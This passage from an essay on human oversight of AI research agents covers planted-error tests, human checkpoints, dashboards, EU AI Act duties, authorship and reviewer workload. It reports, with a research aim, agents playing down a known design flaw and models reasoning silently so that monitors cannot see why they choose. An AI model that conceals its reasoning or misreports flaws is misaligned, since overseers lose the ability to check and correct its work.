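Airports have long tested security screeners this way. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to 1–4% of the bags on the X-ray display. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and learn immediately whether the software added it. By making threats appear more often, the added images should also reduce the kind of misses that Wolfe's volunteers made.

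In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners had seen at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the inserted items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. But screeners found a larger share of the inserted items than of the real ones, so the scores overstated how well they detected real threats. The airport also needed more images over time to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with modest reliability. The number rose from 93 per screener to 189 because most screeners came to find nearly all the inserted items, perhaps because they had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

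A screener who stops every bag will find every planted item, so a test of skill must also measure how often the screener stops harmless bags. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system for hold luggage in which half of the inserted images were harmless bags. A research laboratory would similarly need to plant papers it knows to be sound, to measure the false-alarm rate in the likelihood ratio.

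Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a reviewer approves 20% of flawed papers, like the careful reviewer in the earlier table, or 50%. It plants some flawed papers and passes the reviewer if they approve no more than a set number of them. The table below gives the chance of failing a reviewer whose rate is 20% and the chance of passing one whose rate is 50%, assuming that the reviewer's decisions are independent.

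| Planted flaws | Most approvals allowed | Chance of passing a 50% reviewer | Chance of failing a 20% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 6 | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 10 | 5% | 3% |
| 50 | 17 | 2% | 1% |

Twenty or thirty planted flaws are therefore enough to tell these two reviewers apart. Airports need more because their screeners differ much less from one another. But a small test gives only a rough estimate of the ratio. If a reviewer approves 4 of 20 planted flaws, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 44%. If that reviewer also approves 80% of sound work, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 14.

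The main drawback is the time required. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes a trial in which reviewing a paper took just under two hours. At that rate, one reviewer would need more than a hundred hours to review thirty flawed papers and thirty sound ones, so a laboratory would have to spread the test over months or measure only the average across its whole team.

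Medical journals have tried planting errors too. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter found at most one. If every reviewer had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, only about 14% would have done that badly, so some reviewers were probably much more careful than others. An editor could use such a test to identify the careful ones.

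It is less clear that testing makes reviewers better. *Impact of interventions* pooled five comparisons involving 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback did not improve their reviews, though the results varied a lot. The feedback was an editor's rating, which is less specific than being told which flaw you missed. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests that longer programmes might work, and proposes calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts.

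A measured ratio also applies only to the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing invented failures with replays of real near misses, which would at least include mistakes that AI agents actually make. The laboratory must also keep a list of the planted papers and remove them before anyone builds on them.

### Re-examining rejected work

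A laboratory can plant errors to measure how often its selectors accept flawed outputs. To estimate how often they reject sound outputs in real work, it can re-examine a random sample of the rejected outputs more thoroughly.

The careful reviewer from the earlier table rejected 740 outputs, 20 of which were sound. A random sample of 100 of the rejected outputs would contain about three of the 20, and would contain none about 5% of the time. A laboratory that found three would estimate 22 misses in total, but the true number could be from about 5 to 60. This estimate is imprecise but much better than none, and reviewers would learn of some of their misses as well as their false alarms.

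The audit has to be far more accurate than the first review. If another careful reviewer with the same approval rates read those 100 rejected papers, they would approve about two of the sound ones and 19 of the flawed ones, so about nine in ten of the papers that seemed wrongly rejected would actually be flawed. The audit therefore needs a different kind of test, such as running the experiment again, which is expensive when the great majority of the sampled papers really are flawed.

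The sample should also include work that agents filtered out before anyone read it. At Agents4Science, for example, experts could have read twenty of the 174 submissions that the AI reviewers had ruled out.

### Fixing the method before the results

A laboratory can also require agents to describe their method and criteria for success before they see any results, as Anthropic did in its August study. This prevents the agents from picking the best-looking experiment afterwards and justifying the choice.

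A written plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the results. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* cites a check of 67 clinical trials in the top five medical journals, 58 of which reported outcomes different from those in their protocols. An AI system can make this comparison for every paper at little cost, which is an advantage over how people have done science.

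The same discipline would help the person selecting results. Before opening twenty summaries, a researcher could write down what would lead them to reject each claim, so that a persuasive write-up has less influence on the standard they apply.

However, plans leave no room for surprises. Fleming discovered penicillin by studying a contaminated plate, which no protocol would have included. Researchers usually deal with this by labelling an unplanned finding as exploratory, then testing it in a new experiment with its own plan.

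### Human checkpoints in social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a system that builds this discipline into the software. AI agents propose questions, criticise research designs and write papers, while fixed code prepares the data and calculates the statistics. A person has to approve the research question, the strategy for showing cause and effect, and publication. The person can't see any estimates when choosing the question, and can't see the final estimates when approving the strategy.

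The main experiment had 200 runs on four datasets. Half used this system. The other half used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without checkpoints, and the model wrote its own code for the data and statistics. Three experts assessed every run and found critical failures in 72% of the runs without checkpoints and 16% of the runs with them. The gap was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which few published papers discuss. On that dataset, the failure rate was 88% without checkpoints and 16% with them.

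The two systems differed in more than their checkpoints, so the team ran another 80 experiments, 20 per cell, to separate the effects.

| Failure rate | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Checkpoints and fixed code both seem to help, but the evidence for fixed code is stronger. Across the combined rows, checkpoints reduced failures from 21 in 40 runs to 13 in 40, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in nine. Fixed code reduced them from 23 in 40 to 11 in 40, which chance alone would produce about one time in a hundred.

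Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve a flawed study, because no unreliable claim went forward. That is reasonable for measuring safety, but a person who refused everything would have had no failures. Refusals seem to have been common. With checkpoints, 35% of runs lacked a credible strategy for showing cause and effect, compared with 69% without them. Only 16% of runs with checkpoints counted as failures, so people apparently stopped at least 19 flawed studies. The system therefore roughly halved the number of bad designs, and people caught many of the rest. They don't report how many sound studies people stopped by mistake.

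One case shows how a checkpoint can work. To test whether a Chinese health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation, the agents compared rural people, who were eligible, with city dwellers. This comparison is fair only if the two groups had been changing in the same way before the scheme began. A test in fixed code, which the agents could not alter, showed that they had not. The agents played the problem down in early drafts, later reviews made it more prominent, and the person in charge finally refused to publish. The refusal was well informed because the test had already exposed the flaw.

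Nobody measured how long people spent at the checkpoints or how carefully they read. A run cost about a dollar and took less than half an hour, so a busy laboratory's runs could require far more decisions than its staff could make carefully.

### Tools that direct attention

When people can't read everything, software can suggest where to look. Pal and Mueller's dashboard for papers by FARS collects an AI reviewer's criticisms of each paper and tracks which ones recur. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons, missing related work and too little statistical testing. Over time some weaknesses became rarer, while more papers tested their ideas on only one task or dataset. Someone reading a few papers would probably not have noticed that trend.

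However, the dashboard's signals are weak. It treats a paper as novel if its keywords are rare in the collection, and it measures impact by the AI reviewer's score, so a flaw the reviewer misses won't show up on the dashboard. Pal and Mueller warn that errors in the papers and in the reviews could compound, and experts have not yet evaluated the dashboard. People who use such a tool also need to read some papers at random to find out what it overlooks.

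Tools can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these mistakes, partly because they ran general checks that could not have revealed them.

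A system that is good at identifying its own doubtful cases can save reviewers a lot of reading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of results reliable, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

Scientists say they want to check much more than the final answer. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, is based on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Several said they compared AI answers with the original publications instead of trusting summaries. They worried about subtle errors and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the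 requested method and which files it opened.

Omissions are the hardest of these to check, because the reader has to know about a study to notice that it is missing. Ai2 proposes testing whether agents overlook contradictory evidence, which would be like planting an error to test a reviewer, except that the test would be of the agent. Seventeen people from an existing network of researchers can't represent science as a whole, and interviews record what people intend to check, which may be more than they actually check when they are busy.

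### Legal and professional duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors, and people who are aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it.

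The article will rarely apply to automated research, because it covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A general-purpose agent would not qualify for this exemption, but using it to write papers would not normally make it high-risk. The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

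Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. The policies then make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the people assigned to oversee them. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. A laboratory could meet the same requirement with a planted-error test.

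Proposals about authorship put the duty of oversight on individual scientists. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that scientists must oversee their agents carefully, disclose what the agents did and answer questions about the work. But Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, cites a study in which only about 0.1% of the papers examined since 2023 disclosed AI use, although about 70% of journals had policies on it.

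Mirończuk thinks disclosure would not be enough even if everyone complied, and neither would final approval. An author also needs "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend the claims in their part of the work without treating the AI's output as sufficient justification. They don't need to be able to produce the result from scratch. The requirement applies when an AI's output shapes a judgment, such as which hypothesis to pursue or how to interpret the data, but not normally when the AI only formats the text or edits its language.

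A published paper now certifies both that the knowledge is good and that a person contributed enough to claim it. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the two. It treats "endorser" as a distinct role for someone who has reviewed an AI system's output and accepts responsibility for its quality but, unlike a full author, does not claim to have verified everything. It also proposes that journals publish some openly AI-made papers so that reviewers can see what current systems produce. That would help reviewers judge how much a person had added to a paper, though not whether the paper was sound.

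Warrant is the easiest of these ideas to turn into a check, because colleagues can question the endorser in person. But passing such an interview shows only that the endorser understands the claim, which may still be false. Bergen Davis and A. H. Barnes could have defended their mistaken alpha-particle results at length.

### Time, skill and visible reasoning

All these arrangements need time from people who have little to spare. One person spending two hours on each paper would need roughly eight working weeks to review the papers that FARS wrote in about 17 days. AI companies face a much larger gap between AI output and human review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them.

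One answer is to limit the output to what people can review. *Risks and Controls* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. A study cited in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) supports such a limit. It found that airport screeners with a high workload began to find fewer prohibited items after only ten minutes. But a limit can leave agents idle while they wait for reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its Claude sessions are already idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond, and they expect competition to push companies to remove such delays.

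People who stop doing research may also become worse at judging it. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain some of the fall, and spotting growths is different from judging an argument.

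Mirończuk argues that researchers acquire and keep their competence by reviewing literature, designing studies and writing. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach one day. A laboratory could help its reviewers keep their competence by having them run some experiments themselves. They would have less time for reviewing, but the laboratory could test whether the practice was worthwhile by planting errors in the work they review.

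The written reasoning of AI agents may also become less useful as evidence. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they expected. One of the results, reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take up to about 6 minutes.

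A research agent that can do this much silently could make an important choice without leaving any explanation. Reviewers could still find leaked test data or an invented result in its logs and code, but it would be much harder to tell from them why the agent abandoned a promising idea, or whether it deliberately left out an odd reading.
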